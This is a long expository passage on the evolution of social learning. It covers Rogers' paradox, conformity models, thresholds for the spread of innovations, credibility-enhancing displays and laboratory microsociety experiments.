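Anyone who copies, whether from one person or from a majority, relies on what others learned earlier, and conditions may have changed since. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used a simple model to explore how this affects a population of copiers and individual learners.

Suppose one practice is best in each generation and is worth 10 points to anyone who uses it. Individual learners always find it but lose 2 points doing so, which leaves them with 8. Copiers lose nothing and copy a random member of the previous generation. In one generation out of ten, conditions change and everything the previous generation did stops working.

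When copiers are rare, they nearly always copy individual learners, so they are right 90 percent of the time and average 9 points. Individual learners average 8, so copying spreads. Copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, whose practices may date from before the last environmental change. Once copiers make up 56 percent of the population, they are right only 80 percent of the time and also average 8 points, so copying stops spreading. The population now averages 8 points, the same as if nobody copied.

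This is Rogers' paradox, in which copying spreads because it benefits the people who do it but in the end leaves nobody better off. *Model 18*, another of Mesoudi's teaching simulations, reproduces the paradox and a solution that Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda proposed in 2007. Their "critical" learners copy first and learn alone only if the copied practice fails. In the example above, a population of critical learners would lose 2 points only when conditions had changed, and would average 9.8.

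Critical learners have to notice that a practice has failed, though, so the paradox is harder to escape when practices are opaque.

### Change over time and differences between places

Following the majority has opposite effects depending on why a copied practice is wrong. Conditions may have changed over time, as when a new disease ruins a crop everywhere, or someone may have brought the practice from a place with different conditions.

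Suppose 90 percent of the people in a valley grow the crop that suits it, while the other 10 percent, mostly newcomers, grow one that suited their old home. A learner who copies one random person has a 90 percent chance of choosing the right crop, while one who copies the majority of three random people has a 97 percent chance. Newcomers can benefit in the same way if they copy the majority after they arrive.

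Now suppose a disease makes the common crop worthless, and the crop that 10 percent of people grow becomes the best one. A learner who copies one random person has a 10 percent chance of choosing it, but one who follows the majority among three random people has only about a 3 percent chance. Following the majority does worse here because most people still grow the crop that worked before the disease.

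Boyd and Richerson's early work considered only differences between places. John Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that if conformity is strong enough to preserve differences between neighboring groups, it should also stop better practices from spreading after the environment changes. Henrich and Boyd (1998) tested this objection in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, using 152 simulations in which conditions varied both between places and over time.

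The simulated world has two to five groups, two possible behaviors and two kinds of conditions, each of which favors one behavior. In each generation, people copy others, try to learn the better behavior on their own and sometimes move to another group. People with the wrong behavior are less likely to survive. Genes determine how much people rely on copying and how conformist they are when they copy. Almost everyone starts as a pure individual learner, and natural selection then operates for 300,000 generations.

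Conformity evolved to nearly its maximum strength when conditions had at most a 20 percent chance of changing each generation. It weakened only slightly until that chance reached about 40 percent, and then it nearly disappeared. Reliance on copying fell at much lower rates of change. People learned socially 67 percent of the time when the chance of change was 2 percent, but only 20 percent of the time when it was 30 percent.

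Tooby's objection fails in these simulations because so many people learn for themselves. When people copy only 20 percent of the time, the model's assumptions imply that about 72 percent will have the new best behavior as soon as they try to learn it, even if everyone had previously copied the old one. Because most people then already have the new behavior, a fully conformist copier in the next generation has about an 81 percent chance of adopting it if conditions stay the same.

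Recovery would be slower for practices that are hard to learn alone. Henrich and Boyd contrast touching a hot radiator cap, which people quickly learn to avoid, with spending too long in the sun, which may cause skin cancer decades later. In their simulations, when individual learning was only slightly better than guessing, people copied about 85 percent of the time. They still evolved to be conformist, but less so, because the majority was hardly more likely to be right than a random person. The simulations made recovery easier by allowing only two behaviors, so after a change, some people might already have the behavior they needed, or migrants could bring it.

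Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012), in *Adaptive Social Learning Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments*, modeled changes over time and differences between places separately. In their model of differences between places, each place has its own best behavior. Children copy the previous generation where they were born, and then a fraction *m* of them move. Conformists always adopt the most common behavior, which is the best one at home, so they are wrong only if they move. If being wrong reduces survival by a fraction *s*, conformists' survival falls by *m* × *s* on average. Individual learners can learn the right behavior after moving, but the danger of trial and error always reduces their survival by a fraction *c*.

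If conforming does not lower survival and there are many places, the outcome depends on the fraction of people who move (*m*), how much being wrong lowers survival (*s*), and how much learning alone lowers it (*c*). Conformists take over when *c* is greater than *ms*, and individual learners take over when it is smaller. For example, if 10 percent of people move and being wrong halves a person's chance of survival, conformists take over whenever learning alone lowers survival by more than 5 percent. People who copy at random do worse than conformists because they sometimes copy a newcomer.

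People who move gain nothing from conformity in this model, because they have finished learning by the time they leave. Residents benefit because conformity leads them to ignore unsuitable behaviors that newcomers bring. In *Model 19*, people can instead copy the local majority after moving. Conformity also did well there, as long as people observed enough others and finding the majority took slightly less effort than finding the best behavior.

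Some experimental evidence suggests that people conform more when they move. *Model 19* cites a 2020 experiment by Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath, in which participants relied on the majority more after joining a new group than after conditions changed for everyone. Their average conformity exponent was 3.3, so a participant who saw 60 percent of others choose an option would have about a 79 percent chance of choosing it. They also often copied whoever had been in the group longest, which makes sense because recent arrivals may have brought the wrong behavior with them.

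Conformity was much less useful in Nakahashi and colleagues' models of change over time. Conditions in these models never return to an earlier state, so everyone who copies is wrong in the first generation after a change. Conformists persisted only under a narrow range of conditions, and usually alongside individual learners. When change was frequent and individual learning greatly reduced fitness, success-biased copiers did much better.

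In the valley with the crop disease, a learner who looks at three people and can recognize the best harvest has a 27 percent chance of finding the new crop, because only one of the three needs to have planted it. A conformist would adopt the new crop only if at least two of them were growing it. The first learner's strategy, success-biased copying, works only if people can see results.

Conformists also do better when there are more than two options, because the best option can then be the most common one without having a majority. Suppose 40 percent of people use the best practice. If everyone else uses a single alternative, a learner who copies the majority of three randomly chosen people has a 35 percent chance of adopting the best practice. If the others are evenly divided among three alternatives, the chance rises to 45 percent, assuming the learner picks at random when all three people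 differ. Nakahashi and colleagues argue that conformity can therefore be useful even without migration, because copying mistakes can scatter people among many inferior practices.

### How much individual learning a population needs

As Rogers' paradox shows, natural selection may not produce the mix of copying and individual learning that is best for the population. Kandler and Laland (2013), in *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists*, looked for the best mix. They simulated a map on which conditions differed from place to place, with 15 competing practices that each worked under a certain range of conditions. Some people learned individually, with errors. The rest copied practices based on how well they worked and how common they were.

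When conditions did not change over time, stronger conformity made the population better adapted. At a moderate rate of movement, the average score rose from 0.48 without conformity to 0.54 with the strongest conformity tested, on a scale from 0 to 1. When conditions did change, strong conformity helped only if many people also learned individually. Individual learners introduce new practices, and if too few people learn this way, a good new practice may never become common enough for conformists to help it spread.

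When conditions changed faster, the best mix contained more individual learning and stronger conformity. Even in the fastest-changing environments, the best mix had at least 55 percent of the population learning socially. This is more copying than one might expect from the valley example, partly because many practices remained in use at once. In one fast-changing environment, raising the share of individual learners from 5 to 30 percent improved adaptation, although the average number of practices with no current use also rose, from 0.37 to 1.25. Kandler and Laland suggest that such practices serve as a reserve, since some may become useful after the next change.

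Copying would probably be less useful for opaque practices than these results suggest, because the simulated copiers could partly judge how well each practice worked, which helped them choose well from the reserve.

### When a better practice can spread

In the example of the conformist village, a better farming technique disappeared if it started with less than 25 percent of the population. More generally, let *B* be the strength of success-biased copying in favor of the better practice, and let *D* be the strength of conformity. If the two effects add up, as they did in that example, the practice spreads only when its share is greater than

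(1 − *B*/*D*)/2

Suppose a run of dry years makes sorghum a better crop than maize. If *B* is 0.1 and *D* is 0.3, the threshold is one third. If 10 percent of farmers grow sorghum, that share falls to about 8.7 percent in the next round, even though sorghum gives better harvests. If 40 percent grow it, the share rises to about 41 percent and keeps rising.

A larger advantage lowers the threshold. If *B* is 0.2, sorghum spreads once a sixth of the farmers grow it, and if *B* is greater than 0.3, it spreads from any starting share. A conformist village may therefore switch to sorghum in a severe drought but keep growing maize when the climate dries slightly and sorghum is only a little better.

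Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, derived an equivalent threshold. Governments and other organizations sometimes pay people to adopt an innovation until enough people use it that it spreads on its own. Researchers often put this takeoff point at 20 to 30 percent of potential adopters, which would fit a population in which conformity is weak and the preference for the innovation is somewhat weaker.

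Henrich also uses conformity to explain why some innovations spread slowly at first. Hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20 percent of farmers in two Iowa communities, but only six more to reach 99 percent. If it had spread at the later rate from the start, without conformity, only about 1 farmer in 30,000 would have been using it nine years before it reached 20 percent, which is far less than one farmer in the two communities. Something must have slowed the early growth, and it could have been conformity, but farmers may also have wanted to see more harvests before taking the risk.

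Individual learners can carry a practice past the threshold without any payments. Suppose that, in every round, a small fraction of the farmers who still grow maize discover for themselves that sorghum is better and switch. In the example with a threshold of one third, 1.7 percent is enough for sorghum to spread from nothing to the whole village. With a smaller fraction, sorghum remains a minority crop.

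### How long calm periods can lead to collapse

A few individual learners can determine whether a conformist population adapts to a change. But individual learning wastes effort while conditions stay the same, so these learners can disappear during a long stable period.

Suppose a population of 1,000 starts with equal numbers of individual learners and copiers, and individual learning reduces survival by 10 percent. While the environment stays the same, copiers adopt the right behavior without this reduction in survival. After 50 generations, only about five individual learners remain on average, and after 100 there are probably none. In Rogers' model, the environment changes often enough to make individual learning worthwhile again before it disappears.

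Whitehead and Richerson (2009), in *The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse*, simulated environments in which most variation comes from large but rare changes, a pattern called red noise. During the calm periods, natural selection sometimes removed individual learning, so people's behavior stopped following changes in the environment. When a large change came, the population often shrank sharply or died out.

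Conformity increases this danger. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), summarizing the model in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, write that conformity grows stronger in each stable period and then prevents useful new behaviors from spreading after a change. Whitehead and Richerson found that populations were less likely to lose their individual learners if they were larger, if learning alone had smaller drawbacks, or if people copied their parents instead of the general population. More variable environments also helped, since frequent changes keep individual learning useful.

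Once everyone was a social learner, the population was likely to die out unless people preferred to copy successful demonstrators. Success-biased copying can spread a rare practice that conformists would ignore.

Whitehead and Richerson think their model broadly fits some historical collapses. This fit is weak evidence that conformity caused them, because a society can also collapse when people know what to do but lack the means to do it. The model shows that a long record of success may be a poor guide to how well a population would cope with a change, because during a calm period a population that has lost all its individual learners looks at least as successful as one that still has some.

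### Groups that faced a sudden reversal

In *Conformity and Group Performance*, Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023) tested in the laboratory how conformity affects groups when conditions change. They asked 240 students to choose between two buttons 100 times. Each button either gave 7 points or took away 5. For the first 60 rounds, one button gave points 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. The first button's chance then fell to 50 percent without warning, so the other became the better choice. The researchers had told the students that the odds might change, but not when.

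The experimenters put 180 of the students in groups of three. Each member privately chose a button, and the majority's choice became the group's. Everyone then saw whether they had agreed with the majority and what each button would have earned. In half of the 60 groups, the experimenters encouraged conformity by giving an extra point to members who voted with the majority and taking 2 points from those who did not. Another 60 students worked alone, half of them with a list of all earlier results.

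| Condition | Correct choices, rounds 1–60 | Correct choices, rounds 61–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups paid to agree | 79% | 37% |
| Other groups | 69% | 54% |
| Individuals | 63% | 54% |
| Individuals with a list of results | 70% | 60% |

Before the reversal, groups paid to agree did better than the other groups, but chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.146). With only 30 groups of each kind, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. After the reversal, groups paid to agree had a significantly larger drop in performance. Forty rounds later, they chose correctly only about half the time, although they were no longer clearly behind the other groups.

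The majority became misleading as soon as the odds reversed. Just after the reversal, a member who disagreed with the other two was right more than 60 percent of the time. During that period, being in the minority had less influence on whether members of ordinary groups changed their next choice, but it still strongly influenced members of groups paid to agree.

The payments make this more a test of pressure to agree than of learning from a majority. A member who noticed the reversal but expected the other two to keep choosing the old button would end up 3 points worse off by voting against them, without changing the group's decision. So members could have kept choosing the old button after they stopped believing it was better. Someone who follows a majority only for information would not have this reason to continue.

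Manning and colleagues' models similarly predict that groups can preserve arbitrary traditions much more easily when members gain by following them than when conformist copying acts alone. If one of the tabooed fish on Yasawa stopped being poisonous, some women might keep avoiding it to escape a scolding, even after they began to doubt the danger.

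## Actions that show a demonstrator means what they say

People can profess a belief they would never act on, because they gain if others adopt it. A learner who copies successful or admired people has no protection against this kind of deception. Henrich argues in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* (a 2007 working paper, published in revised form in 2009) that such deception became a serious problem once people had language.

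Before language, learners had to watch what others did. A toolmaker who wanted to mislead them had to make a bad tool in front of them, which wasted his time and left the tool for everyone to see. Lying with words takes far less effort. Henrich imagines a man who thinks blue mushrooms cause illness in the long run, never eats them, and tells everyone they are tasty. Another man might claim that he speaks for the dead ancestors and that they command every household to give him a pig. Such a man can mislead more people if he has more prestige.

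Henrich proposes that natural selection gave people a partial defense against demonstrators who don't mean what they say. People give more weight to a claim when the speaker backs it up with a credibility-enhancing display (CRED), such as eating a mushroom he has just called safe.

### Why the cost must fall on people who don't believe

Suppose a learner thinks a stranger who praises the mushroom is equally likely to be sincere or lying. If offered one, a sincere stranger would eat it 90 percent of the time, and a liar 5 percent of the time. If the stranger eats it, the probability that he is sincere rises to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 95 percent. If he refuses, it falls to about 10 percent.

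The display is informative because sincere people are more willing than liars to perform it. It doesn't have to hurt anyone. Someone who sincerely calls a mushroom safe expects no harm from eating it, while a liar expects to be poisoned. If both were starving and equally likely to eat whatever they were offered, the learner couldn't tell by watching which one was sincere. A painful ritual is also uninformative if believers and nonbelievers are equally willing to undergo it.

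Several older experiments fit this idea. In one that Henrich describes, a researcher visited children aged 14 to 48 months at home, played with them, and then put out an unfamiliar food, saying it was "something to eat". A quarter of the children tried it. When she ate some as she said this, three quarters tried it.

In other experiments, children aged 5 to 11 won tokens in a bowling game and could keep them for prizes or put some in a charity jar. Children who had watched someone donate gave more, and the effect lasted for months. Telling children that they ought to donate had little or no effect unless the speaker donated too. When the speaker did donate, the words helped children apply the lesson in a wider range of situations.

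The children may simply have imitated what they saw, so these results don't show that they were judging sincerity. There is some reason to suspect imitation, because researchers expected children to be less generous after watching someone preach generosity and give nothing than after watching no one, but found no such effect of the hypocrisy.

### How a belief and a costly practice support each other

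Henrich built a mathematical model of a population that learns this way. Each person may or may not hold a belief, such as that a god is watching, and may or may not perform a practice, such as attending long rituals. The belief doesn't directly affect success, but the practice reduces it by an amount *c*.

Learners meet one demonstrator at a time and are more likely to switch to the beliefs and practices of demonstrators they give more weight. Success adds to a demonstrator's weight. Because people can easily claim beliefs they don't hold, learners multiply the weight of a stated belief by 1 − *σ*, where *σ* is their general skepticism. They are less skeptical of believers who perform the practice, for whom the multiplier is 1 − *σ* + *ψ*. They are also somewhat less skeptical of nonbelievers who don't perform it, for whom the multiplier is 1 − *σ* + *δ*.

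For example, let *c* be 0.2, *σ* 0.5, *ψ* 0.3 and *δ* 0.1. A woman who professes the belief but skips the rituals has a weight of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A woman who attends them is less successful, but her weight is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so she is more persuasive.

If *q* is the share of people who perform the practice and *φ* is the share who believe, the shares change in each round by

Δ*q* = *β* × *q*(1 − *q*) × (*bφ* − *c*)

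Δ*φ* = ½ × *β* × *φ*(1 − *φ*) × [*ψ*(1 − *c*)*q* − *δ*(1 − *q*)]

Here *b* is the practice's extra appeal to believers, and *β* is how strongly learners respond to differences in weight. The practice spreads when more than *c*/*b* of the population believes. The belief spreads when more than *δ*/(*δ* + *ψ*(1 − *c*)) of the population performs the practice. If *b* is 0.5 in the example, these thresholds are 40 percent and about 29 percent.

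If half the population believes and half attends, both shares rise until everyone does both. If 30 percent believe and 20 percent attend, both shares eventually fall to zero. When only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on which share changes faster. General skepticism does not affect the thresholds, because learners apply it equally to believers and nonbelievers.

Neither equation includes whether the belief is true, so a population can settle permanently on a false belief and a practice that makes everyone worse off. This requires *b* to be greater than *c*, meaning that the practice must appeal to believers more than its real cost deters them. Henrich's example is belief in a blissful eternal afterlife, which makes a few dull hours a week seem minor. He suggests that groups stuck with a purely wasteful practice should eventually lose out to other groups, while practices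 that strengthen cooperation could help a group survive.

In this model the whole population ends up alike, but real societies contain demanding sects alongside people who belong to none. A later simulation divided 300 people into members of demanding groups and outsiders. People joined or left depending on whom they met, how charismatic those people were and whether they lived by what they professed. In 100 runs, the groups usually survived without absorbing everyone. Average membership ranged from 92 to 265 people, depending on the settings. The groups most likely to survive combined heavy demands with a charismatic leader who lived up to them. Groups were also about 48 percent larger when people could meet hostile outsiders, which is unsurprising because the simulation assumed that such meetings push people toward joining.

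### Displays and costly signals

Economists and biologists had already explained some burdensome behavior as costly signaling. A costly signal is informative because sending it would be too great a burden for a dishonest sender. For example, an employer can't see whether an applicant is diligent, but finishing a hard degree while working full time is much more difficult for someone who isn't.

Signaling theory and Henrich's theory could both be right about the same act, because they explain different things. Suppose churchgoers watch one another put money in a collection plate. In the signaling explanation, large gifts show who is committed to the community, and others reward those people with trust and help. In Henrich's explanation, a gift shows that the giver really expects God to reward it, so onlookers become more likely to believe this and to give. Signaling theory explains how people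 recognize believers, taking the number of believers as given, while Henrich explains how that number changes, taking it as given that people find displays convincing.

Henrich thinks signaling theory explains religious rituals poorly, because a ritual takes as much time from a nonbeliever as from a believer. But a signal can work even if it is an equal burden on everyone, provided that sincere people gain more from it. Suppose everyone who goes through an initiation loses 6 points, and membership is worth 10 points to someone who will stay for life but 4 to someone who plans to leave within a year. Only the first person gains overall by joining. A signal can also be honest when it puts almost no burden on sincere people. A gang tattoo does little harm to a loyal member but may be fatal to one who tries to join a rival gang.

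Signaling theory predicts that people who make the sacrifice are better partners. Henrich's theory predicts this only if the belief itself makes people more cooperative. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice. Henrich describes an experiment by Richard Sosis and Bradley Ruffle in Israeli kibbutzim, in which two anonymous players could put money into a shared pot. The experimenters increased the pot by half and split it equally, so players got back only three quarters of each shekel they put in. In religious kibbutzim, people who attended public rituals more often also put in more money. Rituals may have strengthened their commitment, as Henrich's theory implies, or the most committed members may have attended most often, as signaling theory implies.

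Sosis and Eric Bressler also studied 83 19th-century communes. Religious communes that demanded more of their members, such as by restricting food, sex and possessions, lasted longer than those that demanded less, but secular communes showed no such pattern. Henrich suggests that religious beliefs depend more on displays because experience can't easily confirm or refute them. If he is right, displays should also strongly influence other beliefs that people can't check, including beliefs about opaque practices.

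### Solar panels in Connecticut

Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues provide the best evidence about displays outside religion in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (2018). They studied a campaign to sell home solar panels in 56 Connecticut towns with a combined 1.4 million residents. Each town had a volunteer "ambassador" who promoted the program, but only about a third of the ambassadors bought panels through it themselves. Those who did recruited 38 percent more residents than those who did not, or about 19 more installations per town (with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 34).

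Ambassadors who bought panels may also have been more enthusiastic, or their towns may have had better installers. To account for this, Kraft-Todd and colleagues used the fact that structure or shade made some ambassadors' roofs unsuitable for panels. Roof suitability affects whether an ambassador can buy panels but should be unrelated to enthusiasm. Using only the variation in buying that came from roof suitability, they estimated an effect of about 27 extra installations.

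This makes it more likely that buying panels caused the difference, but doesn't show why. An ambassador who has gone through the process can also answer questions about it, and neighbors can come and look at the roof.

Three online experiments tested the explanation more directly. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from an ambassador. Their willingness to install panels averaged 5.06 on a seven-point scale if the ambassador had installed them himself and 3.97 if he had chosen not to. Part of this gap may have arisen because refusing damaged the ambassador's credibility. No one read about an ambassador whose choice was unknown, so the experiment could not measure that effect separately.

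In the second experiment, 399 people also learned what the ambassador had said about solar power in a private conversation. Willingness was 4.89 when he had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when he had installed them but privately thought they were not worthwhile. Participants therefore cared much more about what he believed than about whether he was a hypocrite. Once they knew his beliefs, whether he had installed panels had about a third of its earlier effect.

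The third experiment, with 1,206 people, found a smaller effect for four less popular behaviors, such as replacing lawns with more sustainable plants and buying only used goods. All three experiments measured what people said they would do. The field study is more valuable in this respect because it counted actual installations.

### Religious upbringing

Most other tests concern religion. Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester asked Americans how far their caregivers had lived by their religious beliefs. In two studies, people who remembered more such actions were more likely to believe in God, and more certain about it, even after the researchers accounted for overall religious upbringing. Lanman told PsyPost that the relationship is probabilistic, since some people see many such actions and reject religion while others see few and embrace it.

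In *Testing theories of secularization and religious belief in the Czech Republic and Slovakia*, Willard and Cingl (2017) surveyed a representative sample of 2,022 people in the two countries, which have similar histories and institutions but differ in how religious they are. They compared childhood exposure to displays of religious commitment with other explanations for belief, including secularization and inborn habits of thought, and found that exposure predicted belief.

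Displays may also affect how long people stay religious. In *Predicting age of atheism*, Langston, Speed and Coleman studied a large sample of atheists who had once been believers. Dolan (2018) reports in *How parents act on their religious beliefs linked to the onset of atheism in their children* that those whose religious parents did not practice what they preached tended to become atheists younger. Everyone in the sample had left religion, so the study can help explain when people leave but not who leaves. In Ireland, people who remembered fewer displays were more likely to have left Catholicism altogether, but not more likely to have rejected the Church while still calling themselves Catholic. People who thought sexual abuse by priests was widespread were more likely to have done either.

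All this evidence relies on respondents' memories. *Cluster*, the documentation for a survey in Brazil, Denmark, the United Kingdom and the United States, lists typical questions, such as how much caregivers visited sacred places or did charity work out of devotion to God. A believer may remember more of this than an atheist sibling who grew up in the same house. Devout parents may also pass on belief in other ways, for example by choosing religious schools or friends. The surveys are consistent with Henrich's theory, but they can't show how much of the effect comes from the displays.

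### Sincere people can be wrong

Even a perfect display shows only that the demonstrator believes the claim. Suppose that when sincere people call a mushroom safe, they are right 60 percent of the time, while liars are right 20 percent of the time. A learner who thinks a stranger is equally likely to be sincere or lying should put the chance of safety at 40 percent. If she sees him eat the mushroom and becomes 95 percent sure he is sincere, the chance rises to 58 percent, and no display of belief can raise it above 60 percent.

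Displays are most useful when the main danger is deception and the demonstrator can know the truth. They are much less useful for opaque practices, because honest people are often mistaken about them. A pregnant woman in Yasawa who refuses moray eel and one in Tamil Nadu who refuses papaya may be equally sincere, but only the eel is known for carrying a dangerous toxin.

Sincerity can make errors more persuasive. A doctor who opposes a vaccine is more convincing if he refuses it for his own children than if he quietly has them vaccinated, but he is no more likely to be right about it. Grimes (2023), in *Exposure to Credibility-Enhancing Displays Predicts Adoption of Conspiracy Beliefs*, found that people who had seen more such displays were more likely to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

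Experience sometimes corrects such errors. Henrich notes that various groups have believed that faith or a ritual could protect them from bullets, and that these beliefs tend not to last. A man who charges at gunfire shows very convincingly that he is sincere, but onlookers soon see whether he was protected. People can never test beliefs about an afterlife this way, and they seldom get a clear test of beliefs about what harms an unborn child.

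### Faked and subsidized displays

A dishonest person can fake a display, for instance by secretly swapping the blue mushroom for a harmless one. Rewards from someone else can also lead liars to perform the display for real. Suppose a mushroom company rewards its sellers for eating the product, so that 95 percent of sincere sellers and 60 percent of liars now eat it. A customer who knows about the reward should be only about 61 percent sure that a seller who eats one is sincere. A customer who doesn't know about it will be nearly as confident as before, and often wrong.

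The solar campaign shows that a subsidized purchase can still show what the buyer believes. With tax incentives and rebates, most buyers could expect to start saving money after a few years. An ambassador who bought panels partly for this reason still showed that he expected them to pay off, and residents could get the same incentives. If only ambassadors had received free panels, accepting them would not have shown that an ambassador thought they were worth buying.

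Demonstrators can also recover what they sacrifice from their followers. If the man who speaks for the ancestors sacrifices ten of his own pigs and then collects one from each of the 50 houses he convinces, he ends up 40 ahead. With only five houses to convince, he would lose five pigs. So a sacrifice that would be convincing from someone with a small audience may be a good investment for a celebrity, or for a company with millions of customers, such as an AI developer.

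People seem to allow for this to some extent. In a 1966 experiment that Henrich describes, participants read newspaper articles in which a famous prosecutor or a criminal argued for changes to the justice system. Both were more persuasive when they argued against their own interests, and the criminal arguing against his interests was more persuasive than the prosecutor arguing for his. Self-interested arguments also reduced the prosecutor's influence more than the criminal's. Henrich's explanation is that prestigious people have more to gain from self-serving claims, because more people will adopt them.

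Social pressure can make a display uninformative without any fraud. If a community helps only those who attend its rituals, nonbelievers will attend too, and attendance will no longer show who believes. People in Henrich's model never choose a display to win followers or favors, so the model can't show how well the habit of trusting displays would survive once others learned to exploit it.

Learners can partly protect themselves from deception by looking for actions that bring the demonstrator no reward and that a liar would find hard to keep up. If a mushroom causes illness only after years of eating it, a seller taking one bite in front of customers is weak evidence that it is safe. Whether the seller's family eats it at home would be more informative.

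## Laboratory groups that choose between copying rules

The best farmer in a village may also be the most admired, and most of the neighbors may already farm the same way. If a newcomer copies this farmer, a researcher cannot tell whether the newcomer was influenced by the farmer's success, the farmer's prestige or the popularity of the method. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to separate these influences with microsocieties, small groups of people who solve the same problem many times in a laboratory or online. The experimenters decide how much each choice pays, how much luck affects the payoff and what each person sees of the others. For example, they can show one group everyone's scores and another group only what everyone chose. The groups of ten who judged blue and yellow dots were microsocieties.

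*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes two common designs. In one, group members work at the same time and can look at one another's choices. Experimenters sometimes replace members to simulate migration or new generations. In the other, people form a chain, and each passes a solution to the next.

### Choosing between two crops

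Richard McElreath and colleagues (2005) gave groups of 6 to 10 people the simple task of repeatedly choosing which of two crops to plant, one of which yielded more. *The Cultural Transmission of Great Basin Projectile-Point Technology I* (Mesoudi and O'Brien, 2008) reports that some participants saw nobody else's choices, some saw the last choice of one random group member, and some saw everyone's last choices. Most of those who could copy did not, even when mathematical models predicted that copying would help them.

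As theory predicts, the people who copied were more likely to do so when their own harvests were a poor guide and the better crop stayed the same. In the models, following the majority was the best strategy in every condition, but people did it only when the better crop changed from time to time. These changes may have made them less sure of their own judgment, although they also made the majority more likely to be out of date.

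Tatsuya Kameda and Daisuke Nakanishi (2002) had groups of six guess which of two places hid a rabbit. Members could pay to search for themselves or see the past choices of three random members for free. Each group settled into a mix of searchers and copiers, and more people copied when searching became more expensive. In a second experiment, groups that could copy did better than groups that could not. Rogers' paradox may not have applied because participants could switch between searching and copying, unlike the people in Rogers' model.

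### Working out which rule a person used

Suppose a woman's maize harvest was poor, most of her group planted sorghum, and the best harvest was also sorghum. If she switches to sorghum, she could be reacting to any of these facts.

The rounds that help are those in which the rules predict different choices. Suppose that in ten rounds most of the group plants sorghum, but the best harvest is maize. Someone who follows the majority might choose sorghum 80 percent of the time, and someone who copies the best result only 20 percent. If the woman chooses sorghum in seven of the ten rounds, her record is

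(0.8⁷ × 0.2³) / (0.2⁷ × 0.8³) = 256

times as probable if she follows the majority.

Most people mix rules, so researchers fit a formula to each person's choices. A simple one for the probability of choosing sorghum is

*P* = (1 − *γ*) × *I* + *γ* × *S*

Here *I* is the probability that she would choose sorghum if she considered only her own harvests, *S* is the probability if she considered only other people, and *γ* is how much she relies on others. *I* changes as she learns. For example, if she expects 10 sacks from maize and gets 5, she might lower her estimate by a fifth of the difference, to 9. A computer searches for the parameter values that make her recorded choices most probable. In 2008, McElreath and colleagues used this approach to estimate majority copying and success-biased copying together.

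This method can compare only the rules that researchers think to include. Someone who keeps planting the same crop out of habit can look like a conformist if most of the group also plants it, unless the formula includes habit.

In 2019, Wataru Toyokawa, Andrew Whalen and Kevin Laland fitted models of this kind to the choices of 699 people in an online experiment. They varied group size and how hard it was to tell which option was best. People conformed more strongly when the task was harder, and they copied more in larger groups. Large groups with hard tasks were therefore likely to herd, meaning that most members could settle on an inferior option. Small groups and groups with easier tasks were more likely to benefit from one another's choices.

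The formula shows how the same habit can have both effects. Suppose people who rely on their own evidence choose correctly 60 percent of the time, and those who copy have a conformity exponent *f* of 3. Suppose also that only 30 percent of the group is now choosing correctly, perhaps because the payoffs have just reversed, as they did for the students choosing between two buttons. If *γ* is 0.3, the correct share rises to 44 percent in the next round and settles at about 70 percent, which is better than anyone would do alone. If *γ* is 0.8, the share falls to 18 percent and settles at about 12 percent, even though everyone's own evidence still favors the right option.

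### Designing an arrowhead

Real tools have many features, and changing one can make a tool worse before it gets better. To capture this, Mesoudi and O'Brien had 81 students at the University of Missouri design arrowheads on a computer and test them in simulated hunts. An arrowhead had a length, width and thickness, each between 1 and 100, as well as one of four shapes and one of four colors. Color had no effect. The score, in calories, was

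1000 × (0.275 × length + 0.25 × width + 0.35 × thickness + 0.125 × shape)

where each term is a rating of up to 1 for how good that feature is. The students saw only the total, plus a small random error.

Length, width and thickness each had a best value, rated 1, and a second value, rated 0.66, that was better than anything near it. This produced eight peaks, which were combinations of length, width and thickness that scored higher than any similar combination. With the best shape, the highest peak was worth 1,000 calories and the lowest about 700.

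Someone who improves a design in small steps can easily get stuck on a low peak. Suppose the best thickness is 80 and there is a lower peak at 30. At 30, thickness contributes 231 calories. Increasing it to 40 reduces this to about 189, and the contribution doesn't exceed 231 again until thickness passes 65. Students typically changed one feature at a time, by 5 units, so most would have turned back long before reaching 65.

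Each student played three seasons of 30 hunts. On the first hunt, they had to copy one of six earlier players, whose final scores they could see, and 76 to 88 percent chose the top scorer. They then experimented alone for 24 hunts. In the last five hunts, members of groups of four or more could look at one another's designs and total scores. Of those who looked at anyone, 81 to 93 percent looked at the leader at least once.

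Mesoudi and O'Brien compared the 18 people in groups of six with 27 who worked alone throughout. The two sets had similar scores just before copying began, but the groups did better in the last five hunts of every season. Whether people played in a group or alone accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in scores in the first two seasons and 27 percent in the third, when players lost 250 calories for every change to a design. Copying let people switch directly from a design that small changes could not improve to a better one that someone else had found.

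If this explanation is right, copying should help less when there is only one peak. Mesoudi tested this in *An experimental simulation of the “copy-successful-individuals” cultural learning strategy* (2008). People working alone did significantly better with one peak than with several, which left copiers little to gain. In a later version of the game with several narrow peaks, people working alone had more trouble, but those who could copy did almost as well as with wide peaks.

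Other copying rules are less suited to this problem. The majority's design may be on a low peak, and averaging two designs can produce one that is worse than either. If one student's arrowhead has a thickness of 30 and another's has 80, an arrowhead with a thickness of 55 gets only about 100 calories from its thickness, compared with 231 and 350 for the originals.

Success-biased copying also requires successful people to share what they know. When Mesoudi let players charge others for looking at their designs, the leaders asked for about 2,500 calories on average, more than twice what a perfect hunt could yield. Hardly anyone paid, and groups did no better than people working alone. Players could see how they ranked within their group, so leaders had a reason to protect their position. In Henrich and Gil-White's account of prestige, skilled people give others access in exchange for deference,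 but the leaders in this game could not gain any deference.

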